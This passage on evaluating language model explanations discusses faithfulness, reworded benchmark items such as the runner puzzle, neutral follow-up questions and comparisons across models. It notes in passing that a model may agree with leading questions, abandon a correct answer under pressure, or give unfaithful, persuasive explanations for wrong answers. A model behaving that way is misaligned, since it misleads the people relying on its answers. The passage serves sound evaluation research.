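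Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend also judging explanations by whether they help people make decisions, and treating them as arguments to weigh instead of accounts of how the model reasoned. Sarkar made a similar suggestion. Faithfulness still matters, because they agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single kind of explanation or measure is enough for every task. That seems right for the tests in this section, since each can miss a fault that another would catch.

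### Asking a model how it solved an item

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. Someone who runs one may want to know, as a test developer does with students, whether a model got an item right in the way the item's designers intended. Suppose the benchmark includes the runner question, and the model answers "Second" and explains that you take the place of the runner you pass. The explanation is correct, but a model that had only seen the answer in its training text could also have written it.

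A model that applies the rule in its explanation should answer "third" when the question is changed to passing the runner in third place. If it still answers "second", it probably recognised the puzzle without applying the rule. If it answers "third", it can apply the rule. That is good evidence about what the item measures, but it doesn't prove that the model used the rule the first time. Trying several rewordings, each more than once, gives better evidence than trying one, because a single change of answer may be chance.

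The question about the first answer should be worded neutrally and asked in the same conversation, with any reasoning still visible. "Did you just remember this one?" encourages the model to agree, and saying that another answer seems better may well make it give up a correct one. The model's explanation may also make a wrong answer harder to spot. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were incorrect, so it is safer to check the answer before reading the explanation.

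Having a different model explain the same answer can also help. If both explanations mention the same rule, a reader could have guessed most of the first model's explanation. If only the first explanation mentions a detail, such as an odd phrase in option C, the researcher can change that phrase, run the item again and see whether the answer changes.
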